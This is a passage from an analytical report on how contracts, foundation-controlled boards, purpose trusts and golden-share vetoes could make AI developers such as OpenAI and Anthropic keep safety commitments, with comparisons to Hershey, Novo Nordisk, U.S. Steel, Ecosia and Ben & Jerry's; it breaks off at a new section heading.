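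### Terms that someone would enforce

A safety promise in a contract is more likely to be enforced if the other party would profit from a breach. Customers locked into long contracts could be in that position. Anthropic has been moving business customers into multi-year contracts with minimum payments in exchange for lower prices, and by June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of such work still to deliver, Kahn reports. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell 97 percent from the end of 2024, so a customer still paying last year's price would benefit if a breach let it leave the contract.

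Suppose these contracts let customers leave without paying if Anthropic released a model that an independent evaluator hadn't cleared. Up to $10.8 billion of sales would be at stake, and Anthropic wouldn't have to set any money aside. Customers would have a selfish reason to check for violations, but also to invent them, so the right to leave should depend on the evaluator's written finding. If prices rose, hardly anyone would use that right.

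Money damages are harder to draft. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss, and English courts strike down sums out of all proportion to the interest they protect. A customer that lost nothing when Ardley released an uncleared model would have trouble collecting $8 billion. A term that changes the price of the deal is safer, like the one in Enel's bonds that took effect when the company missed its climate target. Broadcom's notes already become more expensive when Anthropic misses revenue conditions, and a lender could do the same for a missed safety condition. At four extra percentage points on $42 billion, such a term would cost a developer $1.7 billion a year while it was in breach, so it would deter a short breach less than a long one.

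For promises like WhatsApp's, a court order is a better remedy than money. If the founders' contracts had let them block advertisements, Facebook couldn't have settled the question by paying them with their own shares. To keep protecting users, the right would have had to pass to someone else when the founders left, as Acton did after three years.

The hardest problem is waiver, because two parties can usually agree to change their contract, whatever it says about amendments. A drafter can make this slower and more public by requiring the consent of someone who would gain nothing from the change, or by giving the right to enforce the promise to many holders, so that the company has to persuade all of them. In the United States, a company generally can't cut the interest it owes on publicly sold bonds without the consent of each affected holder. A clause that raised the interest on such bonds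 if the company broke a safety commitment would therefore be harder to bargain away than a clause agreed with one investor.

Publishing the contract would also help, as would a rule that no amendment takes effect until 90 days after the parties announce it. OpenAI and Microsoft said publicly in February 2026 that the AGI clause was unchanged, and outsiders learned that it was gone only after the new terms had replaced it.

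## Giving a trust or foundation the power to choose the board

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the AGI clause because nobody else had to agree. A company can make a promise harder to drop by giving a control right to people who gain nothing from waiving it. The broadest such right is the power to choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can stop almost any plan. This power usually goes to a charitable foundation or a trust.

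### Why a ban on payouts helps

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hansmann (1980) argued that nonprofits dominate some kinds of service because buyers often can't judge what they have paid for. A donor who pays for food to reach strangers abroad, for example, never sees it arrive. An ordinary firm could send less food and pass the savings to its owners. A nonprofit can make a profit too, but it isn't allowed to pay it out to the people who control it. Its managers could send less food just as easily, but they couldn't take the savings home, so donors have more reason to trust them.

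The ban reduces G for the people who decide. If Tolland were a nonprofit, no owner could pocket the insurer's $30 million. But its loan would still fall due in the spring, and its managers might take the money to keep the service running, or to pay themselves more, since a nonprofit can pay any reasonable salary. Hansmann also pointed out that a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares, and that its managers have less reason to avoid waste because they keep none of the savings.

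After OpenAI took on outside investors in 2019, the ban still applied to its nonprofit but not to the investors or the staff who held profit units.

### Companies that foundations own

Foundations control many large companies in northern Europe, including the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Each company sells shares and pursues profit, but its foundation holds most of the votes. The foundation has no owners and spends its dividends on causes its founder chose. The foundation's charter often requires it to keep control of the company, and in Denmark a public authority must approve changes to the charter.

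Steen Thomsen, an economist in Copenhagen, has spent decades comparing foundation-owned companies with others. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than the rest, although nobody could take them over and no owner profited personally from running them well. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Børsting and Thomsen (2017), in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour*, linked foundation ownership to better reputations and steadier employment.

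These results fit owners with a high δ, who can't sell the company and so care about profits decades away. But some of the difference may arise because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already doing well, which can more easily wait for returns. Brewers and drugmakers also rarely have to choose between their mission and their sales, so the Danish record contains little evidence about promises as expensive as a pause in AI development.

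*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied 113 Danish companies owned by foundations between 2003 and 2008. It measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for instance in who sat on the two boards. Companies with greater separation did better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that foundation directors who stand apart from the business judge it as an owner would, while directors who also run it are judging their own work.

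Foundations sometimes use their power. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which held 77 percent of the company's votes, wanted faster changes to the board than the directors did. Seven directors, including the chair, stepped down, and within a month shareholders elected replacements. But the foundation was pushing for better sales of obesity drugs, which the other investors wanted too. The head of the foundation also became the company's chair, which reduced the separation between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend.

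### The sale that Hershey's trustees abandoned

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, founded a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909 and later gave its trust his shares in the company. By 2002 the trust held 31 percent of the company's shares and 77 percent of the votes. Most of its wealth was in that one business, although trustees normally have a duty to diversify. In July the trustees decided to look for a buyer, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

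People in the town of Hershey protested because they feared that a buyer would close factories. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily. The gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion, but in September the trustees voted ten to seven against selling. The share price fell back to $65.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, separated these changes from general market movements. They estimated that the plan to sell had raised the share price by more than 25 percent and that dropping the plan lowered it by nearly 12 percent. Shareholders lost about $2.7 billion when the sale fell through. The trust lost about $850 million, which it could have spent on the school.

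Klick and Sitkoff conclude that blocking the sale left the company with an inefficient owner and made society poorer. They count only what shareholders gained and lost. If buyers would have paid more because they meant to close factories, part of the $2.7 billion would have come from the town's workers, and that part can't be measured from share prices.

Milton Hershey's trust existed to support the school, and selling the company would probably have made the school richer, so the trustees were not breaking their promise when they tried to sell. The townspeople were relying on a promise to keep the factories open that nobody had written into the trust. A founder who wants trustees to turn down a high offer should state in the trust's purpose what they are protecting, because otherwise they may have a duty to accept.

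### How OpenAI's board lost control in five days

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal freedom than most corporate boards. It controlled the company through the nonprofit, chose its own members and owed its loyalty to the nonprofit's mission. Its independent directors held no equity. Microsoft had agreed to invest about $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned the same day. The board gave staff and investors only a vague explanation and appointed an interim chief executive, whom it replaced within days.

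Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* also describes pressure from venture capitalists. Late on November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

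None of these groups could legally overrule the directors. But the staff held equity and had been about to sell some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They would lose that money if the company collapsed, and would probably get it if Altman returned. Microsoft's offer also removed the usual weakness of a boycott, because employees who left would have new jobs alongside familiar colleagues. Tolland's clinics would need something similar, such as a competitor's promise to move everyone's files at once.

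Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to its models, so it could have continued much of the work itself. The directors could have refused to give in, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no employees.

It is less clear whether this tested a safety promise. Fortune writes that the board reportedly acted partly because of safety concerns. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review instead blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. But a board that wanted to stop an unsafe product over its chief executive's objections would need the same ability to dismiss that executive and survive the reaction.

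Altman's supporters can argue that the staff and investors corrected a bad decision. The board had not lined up a lasting successor, warned Microsoft early enough or given OpenAI's employees evidence they could judge. A better-prepared board might have won. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued more broadly in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (2024) that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Preparation would have reduced the confusion, but employees would still have had a large financial stake in the company's growth, whoever ran it.

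### The foundation that now appoints OpenAI's directors

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds Class N stock, which lets it appoint and remove every company director. Bracy (2026), whose coalition of nonprofits and labor groups campaigned against the restructuring, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake in the company and still control the board. The Class N stock also gives the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that OpenAI's articles of incorporation don't define. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release.

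Because the foundation's votes are separate from its wealth, it can sell shares to pay for its charitable work without losing votes, which makes its control hard to buy. But while it keeps the stake, the foundation profits from OpenAI's growth. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $260 billion, and a delay that lowered the company's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation $2.6 billion that it could have given away. The ban on payouts stops directors from taking that money for themselves, but a director who cares about the grants may want it just as much.

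Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the arrangement stronger than an earlier proposal, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. The overlap does help the foundation's directors know what the company is doing. The Danish study is evidence against the overlap, but it measured companies' profits, not how faithfully they served a mission.

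OpenAI has partly separated the foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Giving the foundation the power to appoint directors would not have changed the outcome in 2023, because the old board already had the power to dismiss Altman. Employees would have more to lose if a board tried again, because investors now value the company at more than ten times as much as they did then.

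### Anthropic's purpose trust

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME. His answer was reassuring for investors but awkward for Anthropic's safety promises, because the company had just set up a trust meant to be able to overrule its managers one day.

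In 2023 Anthropic explained why it wanted the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the price of any harm, but the public can't. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have reason to favor stockholders. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to weigh the public's interests, but it didn't give anyone who cared about those interests the power to replace directors, which the trust was supposed to do.

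The trust is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who misuse their power. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and courts long refused to uphold most non-charitable ones because nobody could make the trustees obey. Delaware now permits them. The document that creates the trust can name who may enforce it, and if it names nobody, a court can appoint someone. In 2022 the owners of the clothing company Patagonia similarly gave all its voting shares, 2 percent of the company, to a purpose trust and the remaining shares to a nonprofit.

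*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), written by three lawyers who designed the trust, describes its rules. The trust's purpose, like the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust. Both would lose money if the trustees were strict, so they are more likely to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lax. A member of the public who thought the trustees were neglecting safety would have no standing to sue under these terms.

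Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of interviews. They included Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation, and the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can ask the company for information, though it may withhold confidential customer data or refuse requests that would take clearly unreasonable effort.

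Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

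#### The missing fourth director

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The share pays nothing and never expires. At first the trustees could choose one of five directors, and Anthropic promised that they would choose a majority within four years. They now control four of the seven seats.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, works through the company's charter. In early October 2026 the trustees had filled only three board seats, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis. Their fourth director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had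 elected.

Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three trust directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, he could have decided the matter. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal. loops also found signs that the trust had signed a voting agreement, unpublished by Anthropic, that may limit whom the trustees can appoint. loops expected the company to amend the charter again just before its listing, so the tie-break may have changed since. Even if it has, the trustees went more than four months without the seat that gave them a majority.

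#### The founders' share

When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it added a second layer of control alongside the trust. The seven founders set up a company, Founder LLC, that owns a single Class F share. Under the prospectus, the share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose, and its voting weight adjusts when the company issues more stock. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority usually decides how to vote the share, so Dario Amodei can't control it alone. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the publicly traded Class A shares.

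| Share class and holder | Power | When the power ends or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Class T, the trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Never expires, but stockholders may be able to change it |
| Class F, the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes, including on the other three directors | Starts to wind down when fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Class A, the public, employees and the founders | The other 49.9 percent of general votes | Lasts |
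| Class E, employees other than the founders | Votes on "certain limited matters" | Depends on the matter |
| Class N, business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Usually becomes Class A when a partner sells to an unrelated buyer |

The founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, judging by the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they gave away 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged, they would own about 2 percent and still have 50.1 percent of the general votes. The trust would still choose most of the board if the Class T share were in place. The wind-down takes a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, after which the company buys the share back for nothing. The directors would begin to serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so that a hostile buyer couldn't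 replace them all at once.

Anthropic defends this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have worked together for years, and their votes protect the company from investors who might want faster releases. But their control is less useful if the founders themselves want to break a promise. The Straits Times notes that founders of other companies have ignored investors, with bad results.

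The trust's power also lets Anthropic give management a role in nominating directors. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee, however, consists of two directors the trust appointed, Narasimhan and Liddell.

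### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

The 2023 documents allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to choose most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last option a failsafe in case the untested trust behaved badly. It said the required majority would grow as the trust gained power, but did not publish the figures.

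*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argues that a trust that stockholders can overrule may be unable to do anything they dislike, and that Anthropic has not shown otherwise. A high threshold for overruling the trust would answer much of this complaint, as would publishing the trust agreement.

Mowshowitz goes further, concluding from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The filing's cover page supports part of this, since it gives the employees' Class E stock votes on limited matters and no right to profits. Such stock would make little sense unless employees were meant to decide something the other classes couldn't settle. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes the employees' shares as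 a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

But the cover page also excludes the trust's directors from the elections in which the founders' 50.1 percent counts, so founders and employees can't outvote the trustees when the trustees choose or remove a director. If Mowshowitz is right, it must be because the two groups can change or cancel the trust's powers, which is a bigger step and harder to take quietly.

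loops seems to contradict him, having found nothing in the September charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent as well as large majorities of several classes. But that charter came before the listing, and Anthropic planned to create the employees' stock only when the listing was complete. The two writers were therefore describing different versions of the company, and any power for employees to help overrule the trust probably arrived with the new shares. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure still needs agreement from several parties.

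The founders' share has probably made it harder for outside investors to override the trust. If the failsafe needs 75 percent of all votes and the Class F share counts toward it, Amazon, Google and every public shareholder together couldn't reach 75 percent without the founders, who hold 50.1 percent. The founders would need to win about half of the remaining votes. On these assumptions, the founders can protect the trust from impatient investors, but they are also best placed to remove it.

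In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could help the founders defeat the trust with an ordinary vote, which would be less chaotic than a walkout. Many of those employees joined because they cared about safety and might side with the trustees, but they also own stock that would probably fall in value if the trustees forced a long pause.

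### What the trust has done so far

There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. The trust's visible acts have been to choose directors and new trustees. It made no public objection in February 2026, when the company gave up its promise to pause development.

The trust's public silence is weak evidence for or against its influence. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions, and trustees who choose the directors can get their way in private. But a trust that never disagreed with management would also be silent, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the trustees ever changed a decision. Enel's extra interest payments, by contrast, were public and automatic.

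Critics also question the trustees' appointments. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and objects that at least one director the trust appointed shows no visible concern about catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it emphasized that he had brought more than 35 medicines through a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to deciding when a dangerous product is ready, but he would depend on others to tell him whether a model was dangerous.

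Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". One-year terms make it easy to drop a careless trustee, but also one the others find difficult. Trustees would be harder to ignore if they had the right to publish their disagreements and their own staff whom Anthropic couldn't dismiss.

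The trust also has only a slow way to stop a particular model. Under the published terms, it receives advance notice of certain major steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can then try to persuade the directors, or replace the ones they chose. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, overstates this power by describing the trust as able to halt company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board before releasing a dangerous model.

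The model could already be on sale by the time the trustees had replaced directors and the new board had met. The trustees would also know what had happened to OpenAI's directors, and that a long delay would leave Anthropic with computing bills it couldn't cancel.

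## Giving an outsider a veto through a special share

A golden share has little or no economic value, but the company can't make certain decisions listed in its charter unless the holder agrees. Directors decide everything else as usual. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation hold shares that mainly let them elect directors. Anthropic's trustees could act faster if their share let them block a release directly, as a golden share could.

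The holder of a golden share needs to know much less than a director. Suppose Tolland's charter required the clinics' association to approve any deal that gave an insurer access to patients' records. The association would only have to read those deals and decide whether to refuse them. It wouldn't need to understand Tolland's debts or staffing. But it couldn't make Tolland do anything, such as spend more on security.

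### Choices in drafting the share

The list of decisions the outsider can veto matters most. A ban on selling records would miss the rental deal, while a veto over anything that harmed patients would start an argument each time Tolland changed its software. The list also has to cover ways around it. In 1989 a Delaware court held that a company could avoid a vote of its preferred shareholders by merging into another company, because their rights didn't mention mergers. In 1998 the state's supreme court protected the vote of preferred shareholders whose terms did mention mergers.

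Putting the veto in the charter is also safer than putting it in a side contract. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis 18 vetoes over its board, but said the charter could have granted many of them. Delaware's legislature soon changed the law to permit such contracts.

The holder shouldn't be able to sell the share, because the company could then arrange for a friend to buy it. The company also shouldn't be able to redeem the share (buy it back) without the consent of someone other than its managers. A share that lasts forever needs a rule for replacing a holder who dies, closes down or loses interest.

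Finally, the charter has to specify what happens if the holder doesn't answer. If silence counts as consent, a company can send its request when the holder is likely to miss it, such as in August. But if silence counts as refusal, a slow holder can do great damage. Ardley would earn $6 billion by releasing its model six months early, so each day of waiting costs it about $33 million.

| Veto | Holder | What it can block | If the holder says nothing |
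|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar, 1984 to 1989 | British government | Anyone owning more than 15 percent | The limit stays |
| Belgian gas pipelines | Belgian government | Sale or change of use of key pipelines | The deal goes ahead |
| U.S. Steel, since 2025 | US president | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad and other listed steps | The company can't proceed |
| Ecosia, since 2018 | A Swiss foundation | Sale of the company, changes to its ownership rules | The company can't proceed |
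| OpenAI, since 2025 | Committee of its nonprofit | Release of a model | The release goes ahead |

### Britain's special shares

When Margaret Thatcher's government privatized state companies in the 1980s, it kept a special share, usually worth £1, in many of them. The share typically stopped any one investor from owning more than 15 percent, so that a foreign company couldn't buy a well-known British firm as soon as the state sold it.

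The government didn't always use its power. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in 1987, the Treasury at first threatened to use its special share to keep control of Britoil's board. It gave way early the next year after BP offered assurances about Britoil's business in Scotland. The special share in the carmaker Jaguar was due to expire at the end of 1990, but in October 1989 the government agreed to give it up, and Ford bought Jaguar for £1.6 billion. Jaguar needed money for new models, so the sale may well have been good for its workers. But the share could keep Jaguar independent only if the minister at the time still wanted that.

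### Why a European court struck down many of them

European Union law lets people invest freely across borders. In June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that a state's veto over a company could deter investors from other member states, even if it applied equally to all investors. A government could still justify a veto on the grounds of a serious public interest, such as fuel supplies in a crisis. But the veto could go no further than that interest required, and investors had to be able to tell in advance when the state might use it.

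France's special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine failed this test. The court accepted that France wanted to secure its oil supply, but the French rules gave no criteria for when a minister would refuse an investor. The court also ruled against Portugal that day.

Belgium won its case over the special shares it held in two gas companies. The companies didn't need permission in advance for deals involving important pipelines, but the minister could oppose a deal within 21 days if it threatened national energy policy, and had to give written reasons that a court could review.

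In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Spain and Britain. Britain's special share in BAA, which ran Heathrow and other airports, capped individual holdings at 15 percent and let the government block the sale of an airport. Britain argued that any private company could adopt such rules. The court answered that the government had used its public powers to impose them on BAA. Britain gave up the share, and a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

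These rulings restrain governments, so they don't usually affect a charity that holds a veto in a private company. The Belgian conditions are still worth including, because a holder who has to give reasons by a deadline finds it harder to exchange consent for a favor.

### The president's share in U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel of Japan announced that it would buy U.S. Steel, and it eventually paid $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked the deal on national security grounds in January 2025. Donald Trump allowed it that June, on condition that the companies signed a national security agreement and U.S. Steel issued a single preferred share, Class G for "gold". According to Holland and Alper, Trump had suggested that this gave Americans a 51 percent stake. It gives them no financial stake at all. Its terms require consent before U.S. Steel can:

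- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or reincorporate abroad;
- transfer production or jobs outside the United States;
- close or idle plants before certain dates;
- cut or delay $14 billion of promised investment.

The holder of the special share can also appoint a director, according to an Associated Press story carried by PublicSource. The Daily Upside reports that Nippon wanted the powers to end after three or four years, but the administration made them permanent.

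The U.S. Steel share is unusually personal. *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* (The Deep Dive) reports that the charter requires written consent from Trump, or someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the powers. In November 2025 Trump (2025) designated an under secretary of commerce to monitor the company, writing that American national security depends on its continued operation.

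#### Granite City

The administration's first test came within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told about 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, where the blast furnaces had been idle since 2023, that the plant would stop processing steel slabs in November. The Wall Street Journal reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called David Burritt, the company's chief executive, to say that Trump would use his powers to block the plan. U.S. Steel dropped it that month.

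Trump later claimed to have vetoed the closure. Burritt denied it in 2026, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. Lutnick described the policy as "noses in, fingers out". When a reporter asked him in June 2026 whether the government had exercised the share, he replied "a little bit" but also indicated that it had not needed to, CBS News reported from a company event.

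All three men could be telling the truth. If a phone call persuades a company to withdraw a plan, nobody has to refuse it. But outsiders then can't tell what the holder objected to or offered in return. Requiring the company to publish every request and the holder to publish every answer would only partly help, because U.S. Steel never made a request.

U.S. Steel has since restarted a blast furnace at Granite City. Burritt credited rising demand and called Trump's steel tariffs a "game changer". So the government that blocked the plant's closure was also making the plant more profitable, and the veto hasn't yet been tested against a strong wish to close. Burritt told Semafor that the veto hadn't altered the company's strategy (*US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off*, 2026), though he has an interest in playing it down. He also said that U.S. Steel had to spend or commit its promised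 money by the end of 2028. Semafor put the sum at $10.8 billion, not $14 billion.

#### Whose promise it was

Announcing the deal in remarks broadcast by WBUR, Trump said all steelworkers would keep their jobs and all the plants would stay open. But Burritt told CBS that the company would need approval to close a plant but "can't guarantee things are going to stay open". The workers can't enforce either statement because they don't hold the share.

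The workers' interests and the president's overlapped at Granite City, where closing a plant soon after the takeover would have embarrassed him. Wages are a harder case. By September 2026 U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs were negotiating new contracts with the steelworkers' union, and the national security agreement was complicating the talks, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Noah's *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (2026) argues that the share puts Trump in a bind. A president who can stop the company from cutting jobs will also get some of the blame for whatever it offers its workers.

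Granite City is good evidence that a veto can quickly change a large company's plans without a lawsuit, regardless of what the company stood to gain. It is also evidence that the holder decides what the veto protects. The agreement's legal purpose was national security, but Lutnick said the government was involved only because it cared about steelworkers and the growth of American steel. A later president who cared about neither could let the plants close.

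The share could still fail in court. *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With "Golden Share"*, also by The Deep Dive, notes that the law on reviewing foreign takeovers may not authorize a permanent government veto, and that shareholders could argue the veto conflicts with directors' duties. Nippon has little reason to sue while it wants the administration's goodwill.

### Vetoes in steward-owned companies

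Steward-owned companies use a much narrower veto. Their founders want the people who run the business to control it, and don't want anyone to sell it for personal profit. The founders could change their minds, so they give a small stake, often 1 percent of the votes, to a foundation that can veto a sale of the company or a change to the rules that protect these aims.

Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, adopted this arrangement in 2018. Its founder, Christian Kroll, and his co-owner gave the veto to the Purpose Foundation, a Swiss organization that holds the same kind of veto over other small companies. The foundation takes no part in running Ecosia. Its own rules commit it to protecting steward ownership, so it isn't free to weigh each offer as the British government did with Jaguar.

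The holder of the special share only has to determine whether someone is trying to buy Ecosia and, if so, refuse. The veto protects the ownership rules but not the number of trees Ecosia plants, so it protects less than it may appear to. The foundation depends on its reputation with other founders, which gives it a reason to be strict. But no hostile buyer with a very large offer seems to have publicly tested one of these vetoes, and the companies that use them are mostly small.

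### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker known for its political campaigns, for $326 million in 2000. The merger agreement kept an independent board to look after the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. The board chose most of its own members, so on paper Unilever couldn't replace them.

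In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever, under pressure from investors and several American states, sold the Israeli business to a local licensee the next year, and the ice cream stayed on sale. Ben & Jerry's board sued, but a federal judge refused to stop the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The board believed it had a right to block the sale, but Unilever could complete it first and argue about that right afterwards.

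The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement by suppressing the board's statements about Gaza and threatening to dissolve it. In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, and kept 19.9 percent. Magnum then removed the independent directors. By January 2026 only the chief executive and one director appointed by Unilever remained, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry’s sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Magnum denied removing anyone and said the directors had become "ineligible", some for exceeding term limits and others for alleged misconduct.

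The brand's charitable foundation joined the lawsuit in March, saying Magnum had stopped funding it. Magnum said that it was committed to the foundation and that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", Marrow reported for Reuters. On August 21 the judge dismissed major parts of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). In September Magnum accused the board's former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Ben Cohen, one of the founders, has asked Magnum to sell the brand and threatened a boycott of its other products. He told a reporter the dispute was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

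The owner also has a case, because "social mission" is vague and nobody in 2000 had agreed that it covered the West Bank. A parent company that has to answer for a brand in every country will want some limit on what a self-appointed board can say in its name. Still, the arrangement influenced the company for more than twenty years, longer than most of the promises that AI developers' predecessors obtained when they sold themselves. It broke down over who could sit on the board. An eligibility rule was enough to empty the seats, so Magnum never had to cancel the board's powers. A charter that gives an outsider a veto should therefore also name someone other than the company to judge whether the outsider still qualifies.

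### Whether any AI developer has granted one

No AI developer appears to have given an outsider a golden share in this strict sense, with the power to veto a list of decisions. Anthropic's trust has "protective provisions", but they only entitle it to notice of certain actions.

OpenAI has come closest to giving an outsider a veto. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. But the committee isn't a true outsider, because the nonprofit's and the company's boards overlap. OpenAI's framework also leaves the ordinary decision to release a model to Altman or someone he designates, so a release goes ahead unless the committee halts it. The foundation's wider authority over safety decisions is undefined, which could lead to a dispute like the one Ben & Jerry's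 had over its mission.

Most proposals in 2026 have been for government stakes in AI companies. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced to give the public 50 percent of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chipmakers. Sanders argued that the government could use its votes and board seats to "block decisions that hurt our citizens", according to the American Action Forum. Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent, though the talks were very preliminary in July. Anthropic said it was not in such talks.

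The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls partial stakes like these "golden shares" and predicts "stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". But a stake gives the government a share of the profits, while a true golden share gives it only a veto. Some of the best objections to stakes don't apply to golden shares.

### Capture, delay and a holder who never acts

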